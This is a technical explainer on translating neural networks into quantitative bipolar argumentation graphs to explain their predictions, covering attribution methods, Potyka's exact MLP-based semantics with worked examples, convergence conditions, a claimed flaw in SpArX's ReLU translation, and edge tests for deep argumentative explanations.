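# Argumentation graphs as explanations of neural network predictions

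## Background: neural networks, attribution and argument graphs

In explainable AI, an argument graph is a diagram of how a neural network reached a prediction. Its nodes stand for parts of the network, and its edges record which parts push a value up and which push it down. The idea comes from computational argumentation, the branch of symbolic AI that models debates, so researchers call the nodes arguments and the two kinds of edge support and attack. An argument can be a word in the input, a pixel, or an unnamed unit deep inside the network. The graph is meant to show the route from input to output, whereas most explanation methods list only the inputs that mattered. So far researchers have tried this mainly on small networks and older image and text classifiers, not on the large language models now in wide use.

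### How a network computes

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. The input layer holds the features of one example, such as the pixel values of an image or a person's age and income. The output layer holds the result, often one number per class, and the class with the highest number is the prediction. The layers in between are called hidden layers. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest design, each neuron usually feeds every neuron in the next layer, and no connections run backwards.

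Each connection has a weight, a number that training sets. A neuron multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function $\varphi$. The result is the neuron's activation. For neuron $j$, with incoming activations $a_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and bias $b_j$:

$$a_j = \varphi\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

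Suppose the incoming values are 1 and 0.5, their weights are 2 and −2, and the bias is −0.5. The products are 2 and −1, so the sum is 0.5. A common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is 0.5. The logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, would give about 0.62. The first connection raised the sum, which an argumentation graph calls support, and the second lowered it, which the graph calls attack.

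Networks for images and text often also have convolutional layers. A filter in such a layer is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of the input, so the filter responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. A filter three words wide produces one number for each run of three neighbouring words. Max pooling then keeps only the largest number. In a text classifier that pools over the whole text, this number measures how strongly the pattern appeared at its best match, not how often it appeared. Image networks usually pool each patch separately, which shrinks the map of responses without reducing it to a single number.

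Filters matter here because the case for interpreting them is stronger than for any other hidden units. Zeiler and Fergus inspected the filters of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Barez, Wu and colleagues describe this finding in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals.

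### Attribution, and why its critics call it flat

The usual way to explain a prediction is to give each input feature a score, positive if the feature counted for the prediction and negative if it counted against. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe these scores as distributing credit or blame for one prediction among the features. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods of this kind.

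*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache get positive scores, the absence of fatigue gets a negative one, and a doctor can use these scores to judge whether to believe the prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the input with some features switched off (words deleted from a text, patches of an image greyed out) and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores, and the user sets a limit on how many features appear.

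SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for an example and its average output, and divides it among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from cooperative game theory. A feature's share, called its Shapley value, is the average change in the expected output when the feature becomes known, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. Suppose the model's average output is 0.2. It rises to 0.6 if we know only that the patient sneezes, to 0.3 if we know only that the patient has a headache, and to 0.9 if we know both. Sneezing adds 0.4 when it is revealed first and 0.6 when it is revealed second, so its score is 0.5. Headache adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its score is 0.2. The two scores add up to the full difference of 0.7. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive methods, only this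 division makes the scores add up to the difference, gives absent features a score of zero, and never lowers a feature's score when the model changes to rely on it more.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such scores. LIME and SHAP measure different things. In the set-up of *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a SHAP value is an amount of probability and a LIME coefficient is a slope per standard deviation. Both methods also query the model on inputs that may never occur, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that SHAP scores can be so misleading that the main conclusions other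 researchers have drawn using the tool should be reassessed.

Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, make a different criticism, which would hold even if every score were right. They call such explanations "flat" because the scores link inputs directly to the output and leave out the hidden units. In the flu example, the scores don't show whether sneezing and headache worked through the same hidden neuron or separate ones, or whether headache also activated a neuron that lowered the prediction. Albini and colleagues also call methods that report interactions between features flat, because these still show only input features.

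Even if the scores are good, the omission matters when the question is how the network works. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023) likewise argue in *SpArX* that an explanation can match a network's inputs and outputs without being faithful to what happens inside. LIME, however, deliberately treats the model as a black box so that it works as well on a random forest as on a neural network, and its explanations are flat as a result. Research on hidden units already existed before 2020. Network dissection, for instance, matched filters with the image regions that activate them. Albini and colleagues thought such work was promising but focused too much on visualisation and lacked a general account of how inputs, hidden layers and outputs interact.

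Two other attribution methods pass through the hidden layers, and researchers have borrowed from both to build argument graphs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output value back through the network layer by layer, giving each unit a share called its relevance. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses gradients to measure how much a class score would change if the activations in the last convolutional layer changed slightly, and uses them to produce a coarse map of the image regions that matter for that class. In ordinary use, though, both methods show the user only a map of the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly groups Grad-CAM with LIME as a method that explains sensitivity rather than mechanism.

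### Attack, support and strength

Work on argumentation graphs begins with a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, quotes its definition of an argument as an abstract entity "whose role is solely determined by its relations to other arguments". In Dung's frameworks the only relation is attack. For someone deciding whether to cycle to work, "the brakes are worn" attacks "cycle to work". If nothing attacks the argument about the brakes, it is accepted and "cycle to work" is rejected. If "a mechanic fixed them yesterday" attacked the argument about the brakes, "cycle to work" would be accepted again. Arguments in these frameworks have no strength of their own. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that an argument's acceptability depends on the pattern of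 attack and defence around it.

If there is no mechanic but the sun is shining, the sunshine counts in favour of cycling without attacking any other argument. A framework with only attacks cannot express this support directly. In 2005 Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex added a support relation, which produced the bipolar argumentation framework (BAF). *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (2024) describes BAFs as representing agreement as well as conflict. In the example, sunshine supports cycling and worn brakes attack it. Explaining a classifier requires both relations, because features commonly count for a class as well as against it.

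A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) adds numbers to a BAF, so it can represent that the sunshine is glorious and the brakes are only slightly worn. Every argument gets a base score, which is its strength before its supporters and attackers are counted. A rule called the semantics then calculates its dialectical strength, which takes them into account. If the cyclist starts out undecided, and the sunshine has a high base score and the brakes a low one, the argument for cycling ends up stronger than it began. If the score of the brakes is raised far enough, it ends up weaker. The size of the change depends on the semantics. Researchers have proposed several, which combine the strengths of supporters and attackers by adding them, multiplying them or taking the largest. A dialectical strength is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the semantics, just as a SHAP value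 is hard to interpret without knowing the average output it is measured from.

Two arguments can also attack each other, forming a loop. In Potyka's example, an investor chooses between buying and selling a company's shares based on the opinions of three experts. The two decisions attack each other, so confidence in one reduces confidence in the other. Graphs that mirror a feed-forward network contain no such loops because activation runs in only one direction.

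### Can a neuron be an argument?

A neuron can be an argument under Dung's definition, which lets anything count as an argument, whatever its content, if it attacks or supports other things. Albini and colleagues note that Dung treated strategies in games as arguments, and they do the same with neurons and groups of neurons. A hidden neuron supports the next neuron if it raises that neuron's value and attacks it if it lowers the value. A neuron's bias corresponds to an argument's base score, and Potyka showed that, under a suitable semantics, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) with weighted edges.

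Gould and Toni (2026) object in *Deep Arguing* that reading an MLP as an argument graph does not turn its hidden neurons into meaningful concepts. In their own system, the arguments are training examples, which a person can look at. An image supports others that share its label and attacks those with a different one. The objection seems correct. A graph can show that hidden unit 7 supports a trained network's prediction, but explaining the network also requires finding out what unit 7 responds to.

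One reason to build an argument graph, even though its hidden arguments have no names, is the belief that explanations in the form of an argument suit people. Albini and colleagues argue for this view, citing social science work by Antaki and Leudar (1992) and Miller (2019). They also observe that LIME and SHAP already have something of this form, since their scores amount to weighted evidence for and against a prediction. An argument graph extends this form by also giving reasons for the reasons.

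The belief is plausible, but it had little direct evidence behind it. Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, reviewed the field and named the lack of user studies as a crucial gap, though a few exist. They also report a 2016 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus in which 64 people read part of a discussion and picked one of four arguments to continue it. They picked one that a BAF counted as justified only 67.3% of the time, and in free-form discussions they did so no more often than chance. This makes it harder to assume that formal frameworks mirror the way people argue, but it does not refute the belief, because choosing what to say next is not the same as understanding an explanation.

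### What a graph covers, and how closely

A local explanation concerns one prediction, or the model's behaviour on inputs close to one example, while a global explanation concerns its behaviour on all inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that neither can replace the other, because a feature that matters overall may not matter for a given prediction, and vice versa. LIME and the graphs of Albini and colleagues are local. Ayoobi and colleagues build both local and global graphs.

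An argument graph can reproduce a network exactly or approximate it. Potyka's translation is exact, with one argument for every neuron and each argument's strength equal to its neuron's activation. The graph is therefore no simpler than the network, and Potyka concedes that the networks remain hard to understand because of their size and density. Making the graph readable means giving up some of this exactness. Albini and colleagues keep only selected parts of the network and, for their text and image classifiers, take the strengths from LRP or Grad-CAM. Ayoobi and colleagues consider the faithfulness of LRP-based graphs difficult to establish. Their method, SpArX, merges neurons that behave alike and then translates the smaller network exactly. The result still approximates the original network, but because the smaller network can be run, one can compare its outputs and hidden activations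 with those of the original.

The main works date from 2020 to 2026. Potyka's translation and the deep argumentative explanations (DAXs) of Albini and colleagues both appeared in December 2020. In 2021 Dejl and colleagues presented Argflow, a toolkit for producing DAXs, and Sukpanichnant and colleagues used LRP to build QBAFs for image classifiers. SpArX followed in 2023, and *ILLC* (2025) revised it to compress the network one layer at a time, aiming for a closer match with the original's inner structure. In 2026 Gould and Toni trained networks to construct an argument graph themselves, while *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) and *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) examined how to explain a quantitative argument graph.

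## Translating a whole network exactly into an argument graph

Most semantics for quantitative argument graphs calculate an argument's strength in two steps, as a neuron does its output. In *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) analysed existing semantics as pairs of functions. An aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's supporters and attackers into one number, and an influence function uses that number to move the argument's strength away from its base score. Potyka observed that a neural network fits this pattern if aggregation is a weighted sum and the influence function contains the network's activation function, and named the resulting rule the MLP-based semantics.

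### The translation rules

The QBAFs that Potyka uses have a weight on every edge as well as a base score for every argument. A trained network and one input to it give such a graph as follows:

- Every neuron becomes an argument, including the input neurons.
- A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. The edge keeps the weight. A weight of zero amounts to no edge.
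- The base score of an input argument is the value of that input.
- The base score of any other argument is $\varphi(b)$, where $b$ is the neuron's bias and $\varphi$ the activation function.

Potyka uses the logistic function, $\varphi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, because its values run from 0 to 1 and are easy to interpret, with 0 meaning that an argument is fully rejected and 1 that it is fully accepted. A bias of 0 becomes a base score of 0.5, and a bias of −0.5 becomes about 0.38. Inputs must also lie between 0 and 1, so a feature such as age needs rescaling before the translation.

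Write $\beta_j$ for the base score of argument $j$, $s_j$ for its dialectical strength and $w_{ij}$ for the weight of the edge from $i$ to $j$. The aggregation step is

$$\alpha_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, s_i$$

and the influence step is

$$s_j = \varphi\Big(\ln\frac{\beta_j}{1-\beta_j} + \alpha_j\Big).$$

The logarithm is the inverse of the logistic function, so it turns the base score back into the bias. The second formula then simplifies to $s_j = \varphi(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij} s_i)$, which is the formula for a neuron's activation. Using $\varphi(b_j)$ as the base score, rather than $b_j$ itself, puts base scores on the same scale as strengths. An argument with no supporters or attackers then has a strength equal to its base score, as it should.

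The same rule is easier to picture in terms of odds. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{s_j}{1-s_j} = \frac{\beta_j}{1-\beta_j}\cdot e^{\alpha_j},$$

so each supporter multiplies the odds of its target by a factor above 1, and each attacker by a factor below 1. The factors don't interact. Whatever else bears on an argument, a supporter with strength 1 and weight 2 multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

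### A small network worked through

This example uses a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The inputs are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. Hidden neuron $h_1$ has weight 2 from $x_1$ and −2 from $x_2$, while $h_2$ has −1 from $x_1$ and 4 from $x_2$. The output has weight 3 from $h_1$ and −2 from $h_2$. All biases are 0 and the activation function is logistic, so every hidden and output argument has a base score of 0.5.

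| Argument | Base score | Weighted sum of supporters and attackers | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | none | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| $h_1$ | 0.5 | 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.731 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | −1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.731 |
| output | 0.5 | 3 × 0.731 − 2 × 0.731 = 0.731 | 0.675 |

If the output is the network's confidence that the example belongs to some class, the network predicts that class, but only weakly. The two hidden neurons have the same activation but opposite effects on the output. $h_1$ multiplies the output's odds by about 9.0, and $h_2$ multiplies them by about 0.23. Together they move the odds from 1 to about 2.08, which corresponds to a strength of 0.675.

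The edges also show how each input affects the output, which a list of input scores would not. $x_1$ raises the output in two ways, by supporting its supporter and by attacking its attacker. $x_2$ lowers the output by attacking the supporter and supporting the attacker.

### Why one pass gives the final strengths

Argumentation researchers usually define strengths iteratively. Every argument starts at its base score, and then all arguments update at once, using their neighbours' current strengths, until the strengths converge. A neural network calculates each layer only once, starting from the input. The two procedures give the same result, and the example network shows why.

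| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| After update 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.675 |
| After update 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.675 |

The output's first value, 0.622, is wrong because it is computed from the hidden arguments' base scores instead of their strengths. By the next update the hidden arguments have settled, so the output settles too. Potyka's *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves the general case by induction. In a graph without cycles, one can list the arguments so that every edge runs from an earlier argument to a later one. The first argument on the list has no supporters or attackers, so it never changes. Once all the arguments before a given one have stopped changing, that one stops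 changing after its next update.

Updating each argument once, in the order of the list, therefore gives the final strengths. Going through an MLP layer by layer follows such an order, so this pass is the network's forward pass. It takes time linear in the size of the graph, however large the weights are.

### Graphs with loops

The semantics also applies to graphs that no feed-forward network would produce, such as the one with mutually attacking decisions to buy and sell shares. There the repeated updates may never settle. Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that no semantics based on sums converges on every graph. Potyka gives a condition under which the MLP-based semantics does: if $W$ is the size of the largest weight and $P$ the largest number of parents (supporters and attackers) that any argument has, convergence is certain when

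$$W \cdot P < 4.$$

The 4 comes from the logistic function, whose slope is never more than 1/4. Suppose two sets of strengths differ by at most $d$ for any argument. Their weighted sums then differ by at most $W \cdot P \cdot d$, and after the logistic function the new strengths differ by at most $W \cdot P \cdot d / 4$. If $W \cdot P$ is below 4, every update brings the two sets closer together, so repeated updates converge to a single fixed point.

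For an argument with three parents, weights of up to 1.3 are safe. By the same reasoning, the strengths are within $\varepsilon$ of their final values once the number of updates exceeds $\ln \varepsilon / \ln(WP/4)$. For an error of 0.01, that means 7 updates if $WP$ is 2 and 182 if it is 3.9. The formula implies that the number of updates rises as the weights and the number of parents grow, although Potyka comments that it falls.

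Potyka also gives an example that fails to converge with $W \cdot P$ only slightly above the limit. It has two groups of arguments, with base scores of 0.5 and 0.4. Every argument attacks all members of its own group, including itself, and supports all members of the other. Each argument has six parents and all weights are 0.7 or −0.7, so $W \cdot P$ is 4.2. After about 100 updates, the strengths start to jump back and forth between two states. However, the condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the example network above, $W \cdot P$ is 4 × 2 = 8, and the strengths settle after two updates because there are no cycles.

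The jumping is caused by the step size. Potyka defines a continuous version, in which each strength moves towards the value the update would give it, at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. On the 4.2 example, this version converges to a fixed point of the original rule. Potyka knew of no graph on which it fails to converge, but also of no proof that it always converges. Feed-forward networks can be explained without the continuous version, but convergence matters to anyone who uses the semantics on other graphs. Gould and Toni, whose arguments are training examples, designed their edge weights so that two arguments never attack or support each other, since such pairs can prevent convergence.

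### Does the network argue sensibly?

An exact translation is not enough to make a network's calculation a form of argumentation. Any calculation could be renamed this way, and the names would mean little if the strengths behaved in ways no one would accept in a debate. Potyka therefore checked the MLP-based semantics against 14 properties that researchers had proposed for judging semantics in general. Some are mostly formal, such as the requirement that strengths not depend on the names of arguments or on unconnected parts of the graph. Others are more substantive. An argument with strength 0 must have no effect on others (neutrality). Extra attackers must never make an argument stronger (monotony). An attacker and a supporter of equal strength must cancel out (a property called Franklin). Attack and support must have symmetrical effects (duality).

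The semantics satisfies all of these, and Potyka concludes that it meets the common-sense properties "almost perfectly". Some purpose-built rules do worse. Under DF-QuAD, a semantics from 2016 that multiplies strengths instead of adding them, an argument with an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1 stays at its base score no matter what else attacks or supports it. The Euler-based semantics, which adds strengths as the MLP-based one does, treats attack and support asymmetrically.

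The "almost" concerns open-mindedness, which requires that enough strong attackers or supporters can push any argument's strength as close to 0 or 1 as one likes. Under the MLP-based semantics, an argument with a base score of exactly 0 or 1 always keeps that strength. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, regard this as a serious flaw. In their example, an argument with base score 1 keeps a strength of 1 despite an attacker of strength 1, where they would expect 0.5. Potyka finds the behaviour odd but harmless, since one can use 0.99 instead of 1. The problem doesn't affect translated networks, because any finite bias gives a base score strictly between 0 and 1. Only inputs can have a base score of exactly 0 or 1, and nothing attacks or supports an input.

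A more important restriction is that Potyka proved the properties only for graphs in which every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight −1. Trained networks don't have such uniform weights. In the example network, the output has a supporter and an attacker of the same strength, 0.731, but they don't cancel because their weights are 3 and −2. Comparing weight times strength instead of strength alone restores the property, since only the weighted sum enters the formula. But "equally strong" then no longer refers to the arguments themselves, and a reader who sees two nodes labelled 0.731 has to check the edge weights to know whether they cancel.

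Alfano and colleagues also object that every semantics based on sums gives an argument with two attackers of strength 1 the same strength as an argument with 102 such attackers and 100 supporters. They argue that the debate in the second case is nearly balanced, so the argument should stay near its base score. This is a reasonable view of debates, but a neuron responds only to its weighted sum, so a semantics that gave the two cases different strengths would no longer describe the network.

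The choice of semantics can change an argument's final strength considerably. Alfano and colleagues take a debate about AI and jobs in which an argument with base score 0.5 has one attacker of strength 0.9 and supporters of strengths 0.1 and 0.2. They get 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics, 0.19 under DF-QuAD and 0.37 under the quadratic energy semantics, another rule based on sums. For the MLP-based semantics they print 0.62, a gain in strength, but this seems to be a mistake because their own formula gives $\varphi(0.1 + 0.2 - 0.9) = \varphi(-0.6)$, or 0.35. With that correction, all four rules weaken the argument, though by very different amounts. An exact translation of a network has to use the rule built on the network's own activation function, because only that rule gives strengths that are also activations.

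### Other activation functions, and an error for ReLU

Few current networks use the logistic function in their hidden layers. Ayoobi and colleagues therefore generalised the translation in *SpArX*. For any strictly increasing activation function $\varphi$ with inverse $\varphi^{-1}$, the influence step becomes

$$s_j = \varphi\big(\varphi^{-1}(\beta_j) + \alpha_j\big),$$

with base score $\beta_j = \varphi(b_j)$ as before. Strengths then range over whatever values $\varphi$ can take. For the hyperbolic tangent, for instance, they lie between −1 and 1.

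ReLU has no inverse, since it sends every negative number to 0. Ayoobi and colleagues define a substitute inverse that returns $x$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise. They state in Proposition 1 that, for invertible activation functions and for ReLU, every argument's strength equals its neuron's activation.

For ReLU, the proposition fails when a bias is negative. A neuron with a bias of −1 and weighted inputs that add up to 2 has an activation of $\max(0, -1 + 2) = 1$. The corresponding argument has base score $\max(0, -1) = 0$, and the substitute inverse of 0 is 0, so the bias is lost and the strength is $\max(0, 0 + 2) = 2$. If the weighted inputs added up to only 0.5, the neuron's activation would be 0, but the argument's strength would be 0.5.

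One step of the proof in the supplementary material is wrong. It replaces $\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(b))$ with $b$, which is correct for an invertible function but holds for ReLU only if $b$ is zero or positive. Inputs have the same problem, because a standardised feature with the value −1 would get a strength of 0. The published conference version of Ayoobi and colleagues' paper also contains these definitions and the proposition, and *ILLC* adopts their substitute inverse.

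As defined, the measurements in *SpArX* compare the original network with a smaller network, not with the strengths in a graph, so the error does not affect them. It does affect anyone who computes strengths from the stated rules, because the networks in those experiments had ReLU hidden neurons, and negative biases are common in such networks.

An easy repair is to use the bias itself as the base score and add it directly, so that $s_j = \max(0, \beta_j + \alpha_j)$. Gould and Toni write the influence step in this form, though for base scores between 0 and 1, where the problem does not arise. With a base score of −1, the test case gives the correct strength of 1. The drawback is that the base score is no longer the strength an argument has on its own. With nothing supporting or attacking it, this argument would have a strength of 0 despite its base score of −1.

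For the output layer, the experiments in *SpArX* used softmax, which turns the scores of all classes into probabilities adding up to 1. Each probability depends on every class's score, so no function of a single argument's weighted sum can reproduce it. The graph can end at the scores before softmax, which rank the classes in the same order.

A related translation needs no inverses. Giordano (2021), in *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back*, started from a logic of weighted rules, such as "typical penguins fly" with weight −70, and treated a network's connections as such rules. In the resulting argument graph, an argument's strength is $\varphi$ of its weighted sum, with no base scores. A bias can be added as an edge from an argument whose strength is always 1. Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022), in *Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals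 and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation*, let each argument have its own activation function, which is needed for networks whose layers use different functions. But their strengths must lie between 0 and 1, which excludes ReLU unless one changes the scale.

In Potyka's translation the inputs are base scores, so each new example needs a new set. Alviano and colleagues instead leave the strengths of the inputs open, so one graph covers all examples, and every consistent assignment of strengths corresponds to a state of the network. The graph can therefore be used to check general properties of the network, such as whether one argument normally implies another to at least a given degree.

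### What a learned bias means

Gould and Toni describe base scores as "prior beliefs" about the strength of arguments. *ILLC* objects that nothing in an MLP is prior in this sense because the initial weights are random. That objection is weak as stated, because the biases in a trained network are no longer random. A better version is that training adjusts the bias and the incoming weights together, so the bias does not represent a belief formed independently of the evidence.

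In the example network, suppose the second input is the share of a loan already repaid, and someone recodes it as the share still owed, $1 - x_2$. The network can compensate with new weights and biases. For $h_1$, the weight from this input changes from −2 to 2 and the bias from 0 to −2. For $h_2$, the weight changes from 4 to −4 and the bias from 0 to 4. Every activation above the inputs then stays the same for every example. Yet the base score of $h_1$ falls from 0.5 to 0.12, the base score of $h_2$ rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and both edges from the recoded input switch between support and attack. Base scores therefore depend on how the inputs are coded, which is a reason not to interpret them as prior opinions.

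The base score can still be read literally as the activation a neuron would have if all its inputs were 0. For the first hidden layer, this may describe a real example, or at least a possible one. In higher layers of a logistic network, it describes an impossible situation, because logistic neurons never output exactly 0. In the example network, the output's base score of 0.5 is the value it would take if $h_1$ and $h_2$ were both 0, but no input can make them so. The base score therefore doesn't justify telling a user that "the network was initially undecided, and then $h_1$ persuaded it."

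### The graph is as large as the network

Even a toy network with fully connected layers of 8, 32, 16, 8 and 1 neurons becomes a graph with 65 arguments and 904 edges. Potyka thought the connection did not seem "immediately helpful" for machine learning and expected more from translating argument graphs into networks. Someone with a small argument graph, perhaps written by experts, can turn it into a sparse MLP by giving each argument with base score $\beta$ the bias $\ln(\beta/(1-\beta))$. Ordinary training methods can then improve the base scores and weights from data.

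Later papers have used the semantics in a broadly similar way. *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) adopts it because it accounts for edge weights and is differentiable, as gradient-based training requires. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) presents an algorithm for bringing a chosen argument to a desired strength, and suggests that it could help to debug MLPs. The test used 100 generated graphs for each of three layouts, the largest of which was the 65-argument layout above. The algorithm succeeded at the first attempt on all but one graph, which needed a second. This shows that it works on dense graphs of this size. But the graphs had the shape of an MLP without coming from trained networks, so the result is little evidence of whether the algorithm would make sensible changes to a real classifier.

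Image and text classifiers are harder to translate than MLPs. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums, so one could in principle give each filter a separate argument at every position of the input, but the graph would be enormous. Max pooling takes the largest value instead of a sum, and the MLP-based semantics has no equivalent operation.

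## Choosing which filters and inputs become arguments, and what counts as attack or support

An exact translation leaves little to decide, because every neuron becomes an argument and the sign of each weight determines whether a connection is an attack or a support. Albini and colleagues gave up that completeness to explain image and text classifiers. To make a deep argumentative explanation (DAX), one first selects parts of the network and records which can influence which, then turns the selection into an argument graph, and finally shows some of the graph to a user. Different choices in the first two steps can produce quite different graphs for the same prediction.

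### Choosing the strata

The top of the graph is a single argument for the class being explained, usually the one the network predicted. The bottom consists of inputs, and the levels in between come from one or more chosen hidden layers. Albini and colleagues call each level a stratum. Strata need not come from adjacent layers, and an argument can stand for a single neuron or for a group, such as the three colour values of a pixel or a whole filter. The only formal condition is that every member of a stratum has a path of connections to some member of the next one up. One could select every neuron, but Albini and colleagues expect a much smaller selection in practice because people can take in only so much. The selection depends on the network and not on the example, so one can make it once and reuse it for every prediction.

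In a convolutional network, the middle level usually consists of filters. A filter detects the same pattern at every position, using one neuron for each, so it is natural to treat all its neurons as a single argument. The last convolutional layer of VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has 512 filters with 14 × 14 positions each, so grouping reduces 100,352 neurons to 512 arguments. Rago and colleagues likewise argue that letting an argument stand for a set of neurons makes the graph less dense and easier to understand. One can also illustrate a filter, for instance with the phrases or images that activate it most. The last convolutional layer is a popular choice because its patterns are the most complex and its responses still have a position in the image, which the fully connected layers after it discard.

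In VGG16, the layer after the last filters has separate weights for each position, so a filter can count for a class when it responds on the left of the image and against it when it responds on the right. Grouping by filter hides this difference, because a single argument represents the filter's net effect across positions.

Gould and Toni use training examples as arguments, so they have no strata to choose. Their graph also has one target argument per class, and the examples serve as arguments about these targets. The example to be labelled attacks every training example that is irrelevant to it. The labels already determine whether one training example attacks or supports another, so training sets only the strength of those edges. When the arguments are hidden units, one has to work out from the network's numbers whether each edge is an attack or a support.

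### From paths to edges

Once the strata are fixed, there is an influence from one selected unit to another wherever a path connects them. In the small example network from the exact translation, with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$, this gives eight influences: four from inputs to hidden neurons, two from hidden neurons to the output, and two from inputs to the output by way of the hidden neurons. The published cases keep only influences between neighbouring strata, which leaves six. A path shows only that one unit could affect another. In densely connected networks, almost every unit could affect almost every unit above it, so the resulting graph depends mostly on the test for support and attack in the second step.

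Before applying that test, Albini and colleagues make a separate copy of each input for every hidden unit it influences. The example network then has seven arguments instead of five: the output, the two hidden neurons, and two copies each of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The copies are necessary because these graphs, unlike Potyka's, have no edge weights. With $x_1 = 1$, the input adds 2 to the sum of $h_1$ and subtracts 1 from the sum of $h_2$, and a single argument's strength can't represent both numbers.

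Copying also makes the graph a tree with the predicted class at its root, so every other argument has exactly one target. But it makes the graph larger. With a second hidden stratum, the hidden units must be copied too, and each input needs a copy for every route to the output. In *Neural QBAFs*, Sukpanichnant, Rago and colleagues (2022) considered this unworkable for networks with many layers. They instead used one argument per connection, grouped the arguments that stand for the same neuron, and let arguments attack or support whole groups.

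### Five tests for an edge

The tests use the weight $w_{ij}$ and the activation $a_i$, whose product $w_{ij}a_i$ is what unit $i$ contributes to the sum of unit $j$.

| Test | The edge from $i$ to $j$ is a support if | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | $w_{ij} > 0$ | Direct connections, in a graph that covers all inputs |
| Contribution | $w_{ij}a_i > 0$ | Direct connections, for one prediction |
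| Relevance | the share of relevance that $i$ receives from $j$ is positive | One prediction, with skipped layers or grouped neurons |
| Grad-CAM | the class score would rise, on average, if filter $i$ responded more | Image filters, if the user wants only evidence for the class |
| Critical support | $j$ is active and would switch off without $i$ | Units that can be fully off, in addition to the contribution test |

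The first three have a mirror image for attack. The Grad-CAM test has none, and critical support is a special kind of support.

The weight and contribution tests agree as long as activations are positive. But suppose that $x_1$ in the example network is −1, which could be a below-average value of a standardised feature, and that the hidden neurons use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) instead of the logistic function. The sum of $h_1$ is then −2 − 1 = −3 and the sum of $h_2$ is 1 + 2 = 3, so their activations are −0.995 and 0.995.

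| Edge | Weight | Contribution | By weight | By contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1$ | 2 | −2 | support | attack |
| $x_1 \to h_2$ | −1 | 1 | attack | support |
| $x_2 \to h_1$ | −2 | −1 | attack | attack |
| $x_2 \to h_2$ | 4 | 2 | support | support |
| $h_1 \to$ output | 3 | −2.985 | support | attack |
| $h_2 \to$ output | −2 | −1.990 | attack | attack |

Half of the edges change type. Both tests are valid, but they answer different questions. The positive weight from $x_1$ to $h_1$ means that $h_1$ would rise if $x_1$ rose. The negative contribution means that $h_1$ is lower than it would be if $x_1$ were 0. Someone who was refused a loan probably wants to know what their low income did, which the contribution shows, while someone checking how a network treats income in general needs the weight. The contribution test also depends on zero being a sensible point of comparison.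 It is sensible for a standardised income, where zero is the average, but may not be for an age in years, where zero means a newborn.

Negative activations also make chains of edges misleading under the contribution test. In the last column, $x_1$ attacks $h_1$ and $h_1$ attacks the output. The attack by $x_1$ lowers the output, because it pushes the activation of $h_1$ further below zero and so makes $h_1$ a stronger attacker. A reader would conclude the opposite, since in a debate, attacking an attacker helps the argument under attack. If $x_1$ were 0, the activation of $h_1$ would be −0.762 and its contribution to the output would be −2.285. With $x_1 = -1$, the contribution is −2.985.

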